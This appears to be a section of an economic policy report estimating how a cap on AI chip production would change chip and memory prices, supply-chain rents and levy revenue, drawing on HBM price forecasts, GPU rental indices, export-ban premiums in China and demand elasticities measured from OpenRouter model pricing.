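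The average price rises partly because buyers are moving to more expensive memory. HBM4 would make up 51 percent of shipments in 2027, up from 31 percent. TrendForce expects HBM3E to cost $2.30 to $2.50 per gigabit in 2027. If Samsung's $1.50 is typical of this year's price, that is an increase of 53 to 67 percent, so the memory cost of a chip that kept using HBM3E would rise less than the average price.

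The next table shows what a B200 would cost Nvidia at each memory price, and Nvidia's gross margin if the chip still sold for $35,000. The calculation uses Epoch AI's central values for the other inputs and a 79 percent pass rate for packages. Most rows are hypothetical, because a B200 uses HBM3E and the higher prices are for HBM4.

| Memory price | Kind of figure | Per gigabit | Per gigabyte | Cost of a B200 | Gross margin |
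|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, HBM3E (Epoch AI) | Cost model | $1.88 | $15 | $6,400 | 82% |
| 2027, HBM3E (TrendForce) | Forecast | $2.40 | $19 | $7,400 | 79% |
| 2027, some SK Hynix HBM4 (권) | Unattributed press report | about $3.20 | $26 | $9,000 | 74% |
| 2027, average of all HBM (TrendForce) | Forecast | $3.70 | $30 | $9,900 | 72% |
| 2027, SK Hynix HBM4 for Nvidia (Cantor) | Broker's account | $4.00 | $32 | $10,500 | 70% |
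| 2027, Samsung HBM4 | Asking price | about $4.75 | $38 | $12,000 | 66% |

### Who gains when memory doubles in price

TrendForce's average memory price for 2027 is almost exactly twice the price in Epoch AI's model. The next table therefore shows how the profit on one B200 is divided when memory costs $15 per gigabyte and when it costs $30. The chip still sells for $35,000, and the profits are again before research and other overheads.

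| Per chip | Memory at $15 | Memory at $30 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's payments to suppliers | $6,400 | $10,050 |
| Nvidia's gross profit | $28,600 | $24,950 |
| Memory makers' gross profit | $2,200 | $5,850 |
| TSMC's gross profit | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Total gross profit | $32,300 | $32,300 |

Doubling the price of memory would move about $3,650 per chip from Nvidia to the memory makers, including about $770 for memory that ends up in failed packages. The memory would cost no more to produce, so the whole amount is rent, and total rent would not change. If the four designers and Broadcom's other customers kept buying at the present rate, the doubling would move roughly $64 billion a year, about a fifth of the designers' operating profit.

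TSMC's prices have a much smaller effect. A 10 percent rise in all of them would add only about $220 to the cost of a B200. TSMC could probably charge far more than it does, because it is the dominant packager. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 and 2025 a wafer cost $16,000 to $19,000 on the 5-nanometer process and $17,000 to $22,000 on the 3-nanometer process. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts 4 to 12 percent fewer 3-nanometer wafers for the same revenue, so their true average cost may be a little above Epoch AI's central figure of $20,000.

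Chip designers can also pass higher costs to their customers. Bloomberg reported in August that Nvidia planned to raise server prices by more than 15 percent in early 2027. A 15 percent increase on a $35,000 chip would bring in $5,250, more than enough to cover a doubling in the price of memory. If both happened, Nvidia's margin would fall from 82 to 75 percent, but it would earn about $1,600 more per chip. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that AMD was arranging to share higher component costs with its customers.

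This would be harder under an output cap, because the number of chips would set the price. Any further increase in suppliers' prices would reduce the designer's share of the rent or the amount it could bid for a quota.

### A rough figure for Rubin

Epoch AI's inputs allow a rough estimate of the cost of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, which use the 3-nanometer process and HBM4. Two dies as large as the B200's, cut from a $20,000 wafer with the same yield, would cost about $1,100. If a Rubin chip carried 288 gigabytes of memory, as the B300 does, the memory would cost about $4,700 at this year's lowest HBM4 price of $2.05 per gigabit ($16.40 per gigabyte). With the B200's packaging costs and pass rate, the whole chip would cost about $9,000. At the memory price of $32 per gigabyte that Cantor reported, the chip would cost about $14,600.

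To keep a 75 percent margin, Nvidia would need to raise the price of such a chip from $36,000 to about $58,000. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72 or 73 percent next fiscal year, so it is probably either paying less than Cantor's figure or planning a large price increase. A higher packaging yield would also help its margin, since each failed package now wastes thousands of dollars of memory.

Designers can also use less memory. Since the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia has been considering smaller memory configurations for Rubin Ultra, a larger chip planned to follow Rubin, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026). Using stacks with 8 layers of memory instead of 12 lets Nvidia build more chips from the same supply, although TrendForce expects the 8-layer stacks to cost 10 to 20 percent more per gigabit.

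### Where in the chain a levy should fall

A levy on designers' profits would collect less whenever suppliers raised their prices. A 50 percent levy on Nvidia's gross profit would collect $14,300 from a B200 with memory at $15 per gigabyte but only $12,500 with memory at $30, although the supply chain as a whole would earn the same. A levy of 40 percent of the sale price would collect $14,000 in both cases, as would a fixed charge of that amount per chip. The fixed charge would also work for the custom chips that Google and Amazon never sell.

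A percentage levy on components would have too small a base. Raising $14,000 from what TSMC charges for a B200 would take a rate above 600 percent. If the levy were on HBM, memory makers could use the same wafers for ordinary memory instead. HBM takes three to four times as many wafers for the same capacity, according to TrendForce. Forecasts collected by S&P Global (2026) in January had Samsung earning $0.79 per gigabit on ordinary memory in 2026, so HBM would have to sell for about $2.40 to $3.20 per gigabit to bring in as much per wafer. Its average price this year is $1.67. Memory makers would therefore switch wafers to ordinary memory until designers agreed to pay the levy for them.

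The finished chip is therefore the best base, and the packaging plant is a convenient place to count it. TSMC packages nearly all high-end AI chips, and officials there could charge the chip's owner for each unit of computing capacity that leaves the plant. The charge would not depend on how Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers divide the rent.

If memory doubled in price, a levy of $26,000 on a $35,000 B200 would exceed Nvidia's gross profit on the chip, although Nvidia could have afforded it before. Nvidia could then pay only if its suppliers cut their prices, and long contracts would delay that. SK Hynix plans to sell more than half of its 2027 and 2028 output under long-term agreements, and Samsung wants such agreements to cover 70 percent of its capacity by 2030 (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix bet on long-term contracts*). These agreements fix the price or keep it within a range.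 Nvidia's supply commitments reached $390 billion at the end of October, and most of the latest increase was for several years of memory. A charge on chips would therefore probably miss much of the memory makers' rent in the first years of a cap, and governments could capture that rent only by taxing the memory makers' profits.

After those contracts expired, a cap would probably weaken the memory makers' bargaining position. They are using 23 percent of their wafers for HBM this year and will use almost 30 percent in 2027, according to ITHome's *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌，通用 DRAM 价格仍维持上行*. Halving HBM production in 2027 would free about 15 percent of all their wafers and increase the output of ordinary memory by about a fifth. Ordinary memory would become cheaper, so the memory makers would accept less for HBM. The rent they lost would go to chip designers or, if the government raised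 its levy or auctioned the quotas, to the state.

A cap on computing capacity might reduce this effect. Memory would not count toward the cap, so designers could put more HBM in each chip to get more useful work from the same permitted capacity. Demand for HBM would then fall by less than the number of chips, and memory makers would keep more of their bargaining power.

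## What past shortages and export bans did to prices

The best evidence of how far an output cap would raise the price of AI chips comes from times when buyers wanted more hardware than they could get. If supply fell and demand stayed the same, the new price is what buyers will pay for a smaller quantity, which is what a forecaster of revenue under a cap needs to know. If demand rose, the price also depends on how much it rose, so it is harder to use in a forecast. Where sellers could not raise their prices, customers waited instead of paying more, and published prices understate the scarcity.

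### GPU rental prices since 2023

Cloud companies rent out GPUs by the hour, and outsiders can observe these rents more easily than chip prices. In the shortage after ChatGPT's release, the rent of an H100 reached about $8 an hour in early 2024, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*. That figure probably describes short rentals, which cost more than long contracts. Rents fell through 2024 and bottomed out after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Latent Space's *H100 prices are melting UP* attributes the fall to demand that had been only temporarily high. Barkr, which compiles an index of second-hand GPU prices, says H100 supply returned to normal in late 2024. Under an output cap, supply could not expand to end a shortage, so only weaker demand could.

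GPU rents began to rise again in late 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* tracks one-year H100 contracts through a monthly survey of more than 100 market participants. Two startups, Ornn and Silicon Data, publish their own price indices. According to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*, Ornn also brokers GPU rentals, while Silicon Data only sells data.

The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz followed Ornn's spot price, the price of renting immediately without a long contract, for six weeks from early March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives changes since January that the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz calculated from Ornn's data. 世界新聞網's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* reports Silicon Data's prices. The table shows rents in dollars per GPU-hour.

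| Reported by | Chip | Period | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | H100 | October 2025 to March 2026 | 1.70 | 2.35 | +38% |
| 世界新聞網, Silicon Data index | H100 | January to August 2026 | just under 2 | nearly 3 | about +50% |
| 世界新聞網, Silicon Data index | B200 | January to August 2026 | just under 5 | 5.50–5.80 | +10% to +16% |
| Tunguz, Ornn spot price | B200 | March to April 2026 | 2.31 | 4.95 | +114% |
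| Asianet Newsable, Ornn data | H100 | January to October 2026 | – | – | +35% |
| Asianet Newsable, Ornn data | B200 | January to October 2026 | – | – | +120% |
| Asianet Newsable, Ornn data | H200 | January to October 2026 | – | – | +160% |

The indices show different price levels partly because some use advertised prices and others use actual deals. In mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour on an index of transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?* found that private deals in April were 22 to 27 percent below list prices. Changes within one index are therefore safer evidence than comparisons between indices.

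The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more memory, and its rent rose much more. By late November it rented for $6.53 an hour, according to Ornn data reported in Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. A levy per H100-equivalent would charge both chips about the same, although renters now pay more than twice as much for the H200.

Demand drove these increases, since rents rose while supply was growing fast. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that production of AI computing capacity more than triples each year. Supply could not grow faster because TSMC and the memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive said demand was about three times what the company could produce. TSMC did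 not ration capacity by price. It reportedly turned down requests for more from Nvidia and Broadcom, and reserved some for long-standing customers such as Apple even where that meant accepting less money. Part of the scarcity therefore raised the rents of finished chips instead of TSMC's prices.

Rental prices were only partly free to move. Companies that rent out GPUs on demand usually keep their posted prices unchanged for months, so in a shortage their machines fill up before prices jump. Nebius, for example, raised its list prices by 17 to 21 percent on October 1, 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Most chips are under contracts that fix the rent for a year or more. AI companies took nearly all the new capacity of 2026 on terms of up to five years, leaving little for others to rent. If contracts prevent these companies from subletting,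 chips cannot move to the renters who would pay most, and the spot price rises above what a single market for all chips would produce.

In November 2026, contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell by 10 percent, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. SemiAnalysis attributed the fall to several large blocks of capacity coming onto the market, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). Nvidia's partners were adding more than 600 megawatts, SpaceX was building 3 gigawatts, and new US export rules had freed about 300 megawatts that foreign customers had been renting. SpaceX cut its spot price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力*.

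Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that rents were still rising for large clusters with fast connections and falling mainly for those with fewer than 5,000 GPUs. He has an interest in that account because he rents out GPUs, but other prices were also mixed. In the last week of November, the B200 rose 4.7 percent to $9.52 an hour while the B300 fell 5.7 percent to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

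### From rents to chip prices

A levy or quota auction would draw on what buyers pay for a chip, which has risen less than the cost of renting one. Barkr's index of second-hand prices, which compares each GPU model with itself over time, rose 4 percent between June 2025 and March 2026. Rents for H100s on one-year contracts rose 38 percent in the last five months of that period.

The gap makes sense if buyers expected the shortage to pass. In an invented example that ignores electricity and interest, a chip earns $10,000 a year for four years, so a buyer will pay up to $40,000. If buyers expect rents to double for one year only, the chip is worth $50,000, or 25 percent more. If they expect rents to stay doubled for all four years, it is worth $80,000. A cap that buyers expected to last would therefore raise chip prices by about the same percentage as rents. If they expected governments to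 abandon it within a year or two, chip prices would rise much less than rents.

### The memory shortage of 2025–26

Memory prices rose much further than GPU rents. The steepest figures come from CNAS, which reported that some prices of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones, computers and servers, rose by more than 600 percent in 2025, and flash storage prices by more than 300 percent. SemiAnalysis expected contract prices in the first quarter of 2026 to be about four times the previous year's for one common type of DRAM and five times for another. *Charts of the Week*, an Andreessen Horowitz newsletter, reported that monthly DRAM contract prices had more than tripled by March.

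Supply and demand both pushed up memory prices. Memory makers cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money, then shifted production from ordinary memory to HBM just as AI was starting to account for most DRAM demand. This squeeze on the supply of ordinary memory resembles a cap more closely than the rise in GPU rents does. But demand was growing so quickly that the squeeze cannot explain the whole price increase.

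These multiples are a poor guide to the price of AI chips. Memory is a small part of the cost of a phone or a car, so manufacturers will pay several times the usual price to avoid losing a sale. In 2021 carmakers left vehicles worth tens of thousands of dollars unfinished because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars. Even with DRAM at these prices, analysts expected the PC and smartphone markets to shrink by only 11 and 13 percent in 2026. AI chips are a much larger share of the cost of a data center, so their buyers would probably cut back at smaller price increases.

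HBM prices have not yet risen in the same way, because yearly contracts delay the large increase until 2027. An unconfirmed report puts the spot price of HBM at about $2,100, presumably for one stack, against about $500 on contract. The contract figure is plausible, because a 36-gigabyte stack would cost $504 at $14 per gigabyte. A spot price four times as high is conceivable after the rise in DRAM prices, but very few stacks can be for sale outside contracts, and a desperate buyer might have paid far more than the typical customer would. Revenue estimates should not use the spot price until a buyer or seller confirms such a sale.

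### Nvidia chips in China

The United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. The restrictions limit the legal supply to Chinese buyers, although buyers can get around them through smugglers and foreign data centers.

Two years into the restrictions, Chinese buyers paid little or no premium. TweakTown's *China has 'renting services' for NVIDIA AI GPUs*, citing the Financial Times, reports that in September 2024 small Chinese cloud companies rented out a server with eight A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for about $6 an hour, while a similar server in the United States cost about $10. An H100 sold in China for $23,000 to $30,000, far below its earlier peak. The same report estimated that China had more than 100,000 H100s, worth $2.3 billion to $3 billion at those prices. One startup founder said traders smuggled them in and sold them openly, and enough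 chips apparently got through to remove most of the scarcity.

The premium seems to have returned in 2026, but the evidence is thin. Black-market prices of restricted Nvidia chips more than doubled in the first half of the year, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Reuters and cited in IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). In September a seller in China asked 3.4 million yuan for a server with H100s, according to *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* by SMM, a Chinese price-reporting company. SMM warns that one quote does not establish a market price. The asking price was about $509,000 at the exchange rate of late November. *Data Center GPU Prices* (Laurent, 2026) cites guides that price an eight-GPU H100 server at $250,000 to $320,000 elsewhere, so the Chinese buyer would pay 59 to 104 percent more.

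Chinese rents do not support a premium that large. In October a Beijing buyer offered 88,000 yuan a month for an H100 server, the highest bid in SMM's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000*. That is about $2.29 per GPU-hour for eight GPUs running 720 hours, less than the $2.74 that renters paid elsewhere. At that rent, the 3.4-million-yuan server would take 39 months to earn back its price, compared with 16 to 20 months for a server bought outside China. The 3.4-million-yuan quote may have been unusually high, or buyers may pay extra to control their own machines.

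Supply to China tightened while demand grew. In March 2026, uncertainty over US rules stalled sales of the H200 to China, and Nvidia reassigned the TSMC capacity reserved for them to its new Rubin chips, according to CNAS. Black-market prices are free to move, but they also cover the smugglers' costs and legal risk, so not all of the premium is scarcity rent. But Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in foreign data centers, which held the premium down. A worldwide cap would remove that alternative. None of the black-market premium reached a public treasury, and a levy that smugglers could avoid in the same way would have a low capture rate.

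### Cryptocurrency miners on Vast.ai

Vast.ai is an online marketplace where owners rent out GPUs, including consumer models far cheaper than an H100. In spring 2026, miners of a cryptocurrency called Pearl rented many of them. Pearl rewards miners with tokens for multiplying large tables of numbers, which it markets as useful AI work. Basu (2026) found in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* that the main mining program multiplied random numbers and apparently did no AI work.

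The share of budget GPUs in use rose from 57 to 94 percent, and their average price rose by 38 percent. Basu concludes that mining accounted for the whole 37-point increase in use, or about 740 of roughly 2,000 budget machines.

The price rise is weak evidence of what happens when a cap removes more than a third of the chips. Supply did not fall, and 43 percent of the machines were idle beforehand, so the miners could have rented all 740 without taking a machine from anyone else. The price rise therefore does not show how much other renters would have paid to keep theirs.

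Between March and mid-May, mining raised the share of RTX 3090 GPUs in use from 57 to 77 percent, but the price stayed at about $0.15 an hour. On May 15 a company released easy-to-use mining software. The share in use passed 95 percent within days, and the median price rose 90 percent in two weeks, to $0.276. The price barely moved while many machines were idle. A cap on AI chips would take effect in a market with almost no idle machines, so prices could start to rise as soon as supply fell short.

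The 90 percent rise was probably a peak, since Basu's comparison over a longer period puts the RTX 3090's rent at $0.20 an hour, an increase of 31 percent. Miners had little reason to pay more, because an RTX 3090 earned 0.26 tokens an hour, worth $0.198 at June's price of $0.76 per token. At the peak token price of $1.70, it earned $0.44. The rise in rents therefore reflects the value of Pearl's token as well as the scarcity of GPUs.

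Basu also tries to separate the effect of mining from the general growth in demand for AI, using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a group mostly unaffected by it. Rents of H100s and H200s, which few miners used, rose by about 15 percent over the same period, so Basu attributes the remaining 23 percentage points to mining.

The 23 percent estimate assumes that, without mining, prices in both groups would have changed by the same percentage. If AI companies' demand raised the price of data-center GPUs more than that of consumer models, subtracting the full 15 percent removes too much. Miners also rented some H100s, which would have pushed up prices in the comparison group. The effect of mining could therefore be greater than 23 percent. The study is a preprint by one author, and prices of the individual models it lists rose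 by 31 to 80 percent.

Basu puts the extra cost to renters at $600,000 a year and calls it a deadweight loss, meaning a loss that benefits nobody. But most of it was a transfer to the owners of the machines, who could charge more because machines were scarce.

### Why contract prices lag

Spot prices can change daily, while a contract fixes the price until it expires. AI companies sign contracts to be sure of having chips, and cloud companies use the promised income to borrow money to buy those chips. Memory makers also use contracts to protect themselves against the next slump. The average price customers pay therefore follows the spot price slowly, as new contracts replace old ones.

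Spot prices can be a misleading guide to future contract prices, though Tunguz uses them that way. In the first quarter of 2026, H100 and B200 rents on Ornn's index dipped to about 23 percent below their January level, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), while one-year H100 contract prices rose over the same months in SemiAnalysis' survey.

Under a cap, the lag would leave sellers with less money for a levy or quota auction in the first years. The next table uses the same invented industry as before, in which output falls from 100 chips to 50 and the market price doubles from $30 to $60. In this example, makers sell a fifth of their chips at the spot price and the rest under three-year contracts, a third of which come up for renewal at the start of each year.

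| Year of the cap | Share of chips sold at the new price | Average price | Cap-induced rent received by sellers | Cap-induced rent kept by customers with old contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | $44 | $700 | $800 |
| 2 | 73% | $52 | $1,100 | $400 |
| 3 | 100% | $60 | $1,500 | $0 |

A government that looked only at the spot price might set a levy of $30 a chip, expecting to take only the rent created by the cap. In the first year, the levy would raise $1,500 from sellers who had gained only $700 from the higher price, and the other $800 would come out of their existing rent. A maker with thin margins might stop production. A percentage levy would adjust to the prices customers paid, but it would raise less at first.

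Auctioning the quotas to chip buyers would avoid much of the delay, because a cloud company with an old contract at $30 would pay up to the full $30 difference for permission to receive each chip. But a cloud company that had already rented out those chips at a fixed price for five years could not pass the cost on, so the economic rent would go to the AI company using them. Governments could let AI companies bid too, or pass a law allowing sellers to add the levy to prices already agreed.

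The delay might also be shorter than in the example. Musk has said that either party can end SpaceX's agreements to rent out computing capacity, so some prices could change within months. If a cap halved output, chipmakers could not honor all their contracts, and who gained would depend on the terms of cancellation or renegotiation.

### The range of price rises

These cases support a price rise of roughly 20 to 160 percent for AI chips, with a doubling near the middle. A B200 that sells for $35,000 today would then cost between $42,000 and $91,000. The low end comes from Barkr's index, which rose 18 percent between July 2024 and March 2026, and from Basu's estimate of 23 percent for mining. The high end is the increase in H200 rents in Ornn's data, and chip prices would rise that much only if buyers expected the scarcity to last for most of a chip's life. Memory prices rose several times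 more, but the buyers of ordinary memory could absorb the increase more easily.

The range does not correspond to a cap of any particular size. Most of these increases occurred while the supply of AI chips was growing quickly, so a cap that cut output could push prices above this range if demand kept growing. If as many chips were under contract as in the invented example, a 20 to 160 percent rise in the spot price would raise the average price by only 9 to 75 percent in the first year.

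## How far demand for computing falls when its price rises

Prices in past shortages show what buyers paid, but not how they would respond to a cap of a given size. To predict that, a forecaster needs the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is the same at every price, then

capped price / old price = (old quantity / capped quantity)^(1/elasticity)

The old quantity is the number of chips buyers would have bought at the old price in the same year, not the number they bought the year before. In a fast-growing market, a cap that froze production at the previous year's level would therefore count as a deep cut.

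For large changes, dividing the percentage fall in sales by the percentage rise in price gives a different elasticity from the formula. If the price doubles and sales halve, the division gives 0.5 (50 percent over 100 percent), while the formula gives 1 because it compounds many small steps. The elasticities below use the formula.

Multiplying price by quantity gives the effect on chip revenue:

capped revenue / old revenue = (old quantity / capped quantity)^(1/elasticity − 1)

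A cap raises revenue when the elasticity is below one, which makes the exponent positive, and lowers revenue when the elasticity is above one and the exponent is negative. The next table shows the effect of a cap that halves output. The last column is for a seller with a 75 percent gross margin before the cap.

| Elasticity | New price as a multiple of the old | Change in chip revenue | Change in gross profit |
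|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | +100% | +150% |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | +35% | +63% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 | +17% |
| 1.11 | 1.9 | −7% | +8% |
| 1.33 | 1.7 | −16% | −5% |
| 2 | 1.4 | −29% | −22% |

At an elasticity of 1.11, profit rises although revenue falls, because the seller also saves the cost of the chips it no longer makes.

### Evidence from the prices of AI models

The measured elasticities come from the market for AI models, not chips. Developers pay for models by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Many buy through OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives access to hundreds of models.

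Several companies often host the same open-source model at different prices. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared the number of tokens each host processed per day with its price, adjusting for speed and for the length of text it accepted. Across all models, a 1 percent higher price went with 0.55 percent fewer tokens. That understates the response to price, because better models both cost more and attract more use. Among hosts of the same model, a 1 percent higher price went with 1.08 percent fewer tokens. The preferred estimate, based on changes in one host's price relative to the others, was 1.11 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

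Even this estimate mostly reflects how readily buyers switch hosts. A developer whose host raises its price can buy the same model elsewhere. OpenRouter's software picks the host for many customers, partly by price, so some of the response to price is automatic. But a cap on chips would raise costs for every host at once. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the elasticity of the whole market to be substantially smaller.

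*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) repeats the analysis with OpenRouter's internal records, which are more detailed than the public figures. The two simpler comparisons give elasticities of 0.45 and 1.17, similar to the earlier ones. But in the strictest comparison, higher prices went with slightly more use, and the relationship was not statistically significant. The confidence interval for that comparison excludes elasticities above about 0.4, so it does not overlap with the earlier one.

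Neither result is secure. Hosts of open-source models changed their prices in only 5.5 percent of weeks, so the strictest comparison relies on few price changes. If hosts raise prices when they are busy, buyers would also look less sensitive to price than they are. Both analyses use listed prices, but *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* shows that the price customers paid fell by about 30 percent in 2025 while the average listed price stayed roughly constant. Measurement errors like this usually bias an estimated elasticity toward zero.

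*State of AI* (2026) gives a much lower figure. It plots the cost of each model on OpenRouter against its total use, and a price 10 percent lower went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. If demand for computing had that elasticity, halving the supply would multiply the price at least 20,000-fold. The comparison mixes models of very different quality. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 cost 13 times as much per token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and developers used it slightly more.

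### What happened when OpenAI cut its prices

A sudden discount is a better test, because the model stays the same while its price changes. From July 27 to August 14, 2026, OpenAI halved the prices of GPT‑5.6 Terra and Luna on OpenRouter. On July 30 it also cut their list prices, by 20 percent for Terra and 80 percent for Luna (OpenAI, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026), which brought the combined discounts to 60 and 90 percent.

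Daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and daily use of Luna 13.8-fold after price cuts, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. Use of Sol, a model in the same family whose price did not change, rose only 11 percent. After subtracting that growth, the price elasticity of demand is about 1.8 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna.

These are elasticities for single products, and some of the new customers came from competitors. The two models' share of all tokens rose from 0.7 to 7.8 percent, and according to OpenRouter, about three-quarters of that gain came from other companies' models. However, most of those companies also processed more tokens, so part of the increase may have been new demand.

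Factors other than price also affected use. When the OpenRouter discount ended, the price of both models doubled, yet their daily use over the next six days averaged 38 percent more than during the discount. Developers who had built products around the models may have kept expanding them. It is hard to describe a response that continues after the price goes back up with any elasticity.

Market-wide totals are even harder to interpret. Vercel (2026), which runs a similar service, reported that its customers' average price per token fell 13.6 percent in July while their spending rose 37 percent. If the lower price had caused all the growth, the elasticity would be above 3. But demand was growing for other reasons, and customers were moving to cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a shift that lowers the average price even if no model becomes cheaper.

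### A low assumption and a high one

Researchers who model energy use need an elasticity for AI computing, but nobody has measured it well. In *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) assumed a range of 0.2 to 0.7, based on studies of internet services and Bitcoin adoption. They reasoned that buyers would give little attention to the price of electricity and computing because these are a small part of the value of AI services.

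Their main scenario uses an elasticity of 0.7, and they also tested 0.2 and 1.2. Electricity use by American AI data centers changed by no more than 5 percent, so they concluded that price has little influence on it. This is probably because the price of AI computing moves little in their scenarios. If a cap halved the supply of computing, the price would rise 32-fold with an elasticity of 0.2, but by less than 80 percent with an elasticity of 1.2. An estimate of revenue from a cap would therefore depend mainly on the elasticity chosen.

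Other researchers expect demand to be much more elastic. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, argue that cheaper AI raises total spending on it, because developers redesign their products. When tokens are cheaper, a developer can let an AI agent reason for longer, remember more and use more outside tools, all of which take more tokens per task. In an invented example, the price of a token halves, the developer uses 60 percent more tokens per task, and customers order 50 percent more tasks. Token use rises to 2.4 times its previous level and spending rises by 20 percent, which implies an elasticity of about 1.26.

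More efficient use of a resource can increase the total amount used, which economists call the Jevons paradox. If the effect also works in reverse, a cap would lead developers to simplify their agents, and spending on computing would fall.

Zhang and Zhang derive the result mathematically and then simulate it, but the simulation uses the same mechanisms as the theory, so it cannot show whether developers behave this way. The result is also less certain to hold in reverse, when prices rise, because a company that has reorganized its work around a capable agent may pay more to keep it, even if it would never have bought the agent at the higher price.

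Demirer and colleagues doubt that the paradox operates in the short run, since the elasticity they estimate for single hosts is barely above one and the elasticity for the whole market must be lower. They allow that it may operate over several years, because companies take time to decide how much AI to use. Demand would probably be less elastic under a cap that lasted only a year or two than under one that companies expected to be permanent.

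### Why demand for chips is different

Chips are only part of the cost of running a data center, which also needs buildings, power, cooling and networking. In a hypothetical example, chips account for half the cost of producing tokens, and AI companies pass all their costs on to customers. If the price of chips doubles, tokens become 50 percent more expensive. With a token elasticity of 1.11, customers use 36 percent fewer tokens, which reduces demand for chips by the same percentage. Spending on chips rises by 28 percent, although spending on tokens falls. The elasticity of demand for chips over that range is only about 0.65.

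As chips become more expensive, they make up more of the cost of tokens, reaching two-thirds after the chip price doubles. Each further percentage increase in the chip price then raises the price of tokens by more, so the chip elasticity rises toward the token elasticity as a cap gets tighter.

The example assumes that every token takes the same amount of computing, but AI companies can reduce that amount. Tunguz (2026), in *There's not enough AI*, calculates that mid-priced models reach 96 percent of the best models' score on an index of intelligence at about 40 percent of the cost. He expects customers who cannot afford the best models to move to cheaper ones. The lower prices of these models suggest, but do not prove, that they need fewer chips per token. If they do, a higher chip price would reduce demand for chips by a larger percentage than demand for tokens.

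Better software could make each chip more or less valuable. OpenAI credits the price cuts for Terra and Luna to efficiency gains, some of which GPT‑5.6 helped to find. A cap would give AI companies more reason to look for such gains, which could let each chip produce more tokens. If demand for tokens is elastic, customers buy so many more that each chip becomes more valuable and the cap raises more money, whereas inelastic demand makes each chip less valuable.

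Recent prices are consistent with elastic demand. Nvidia's Colette Kress told analysts in November that token prices had fallen nearly 60 percent since May, while customers renewing rentals of older chips paid up to twice their original rate (Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026)). But better models brought in new customers over the same months, which would have raised rents even if demand were inelastic.

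Chips already in use make demand for new chips more elastic. In the earlier example with 200 old chips, halving a year's output reduces the total in use only from 300 to 250. If the elasticity of demand for computing is 0.5, applying the formula to the total gives a price rise of 44 percent in the first year, whereas applying it to new chips alone gives a quadrupling. Chip revenue falls by 28 percent that year. By the third year, 350 chips are in use instead of 500, the price has doubled, and revenue is back to where it started. Buyers who expected these increases would pay more from the beginning, so revenue would recover sooner.

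For small cuts, the elasticity of demand for new chips is the elasticity of demand for computing divided by new chips' share of total computing capacity. In the example, that share is one-third, so an elasticity of 0.5 for computing becomes 1.5 for new chips. The real share is probably larger. If production of computing capacity at least triples each year, as the Center for a New American Security estimates, the latest year's chips provide at least two-thirds of all capacity. The elasticity for new chips would then be at most 0.75.

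### What Nvidia's margin implies

Nvidia's gross margin offers a way to estimate elasticity without any data on buyers. A seller that maximizes its profit sets its price so that

gross margin = 1 / elasticity

In a hypothetical example, a company sells 100 chips at $100 each, and each costs $25 to make, a 75 percent margin. If it sells one chip fewer, it loses $75 of profit. If the elasticity of demand is 1.33, selling one fewer also lets it raise the price of the other 99 chips by 0.75 percent, or $0.75 each, which brings in about $74. The gain roughly offsets the loss, so the company has no reason to change its output.

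A margin of about 75 percent would imply that Nvidia faces a demand elasticity of about 1.33. A cap would then add nothing to its profit, and one that halved output would reduce its gross profit by about 5 percent.

The supply chain as a whole would lose more than Nvidia. Nvidia pays its suppliers $6,400 for a B200 that sells for $35,000, but the chain's production cost is only about $2,700. Nvidia bases its price on what it pays suppliers, so the price is already higher than the one that would maximize the companies' combined profit. If the elasticity were 1.33, halving output would reduce their combined gross profit by 13 percent.

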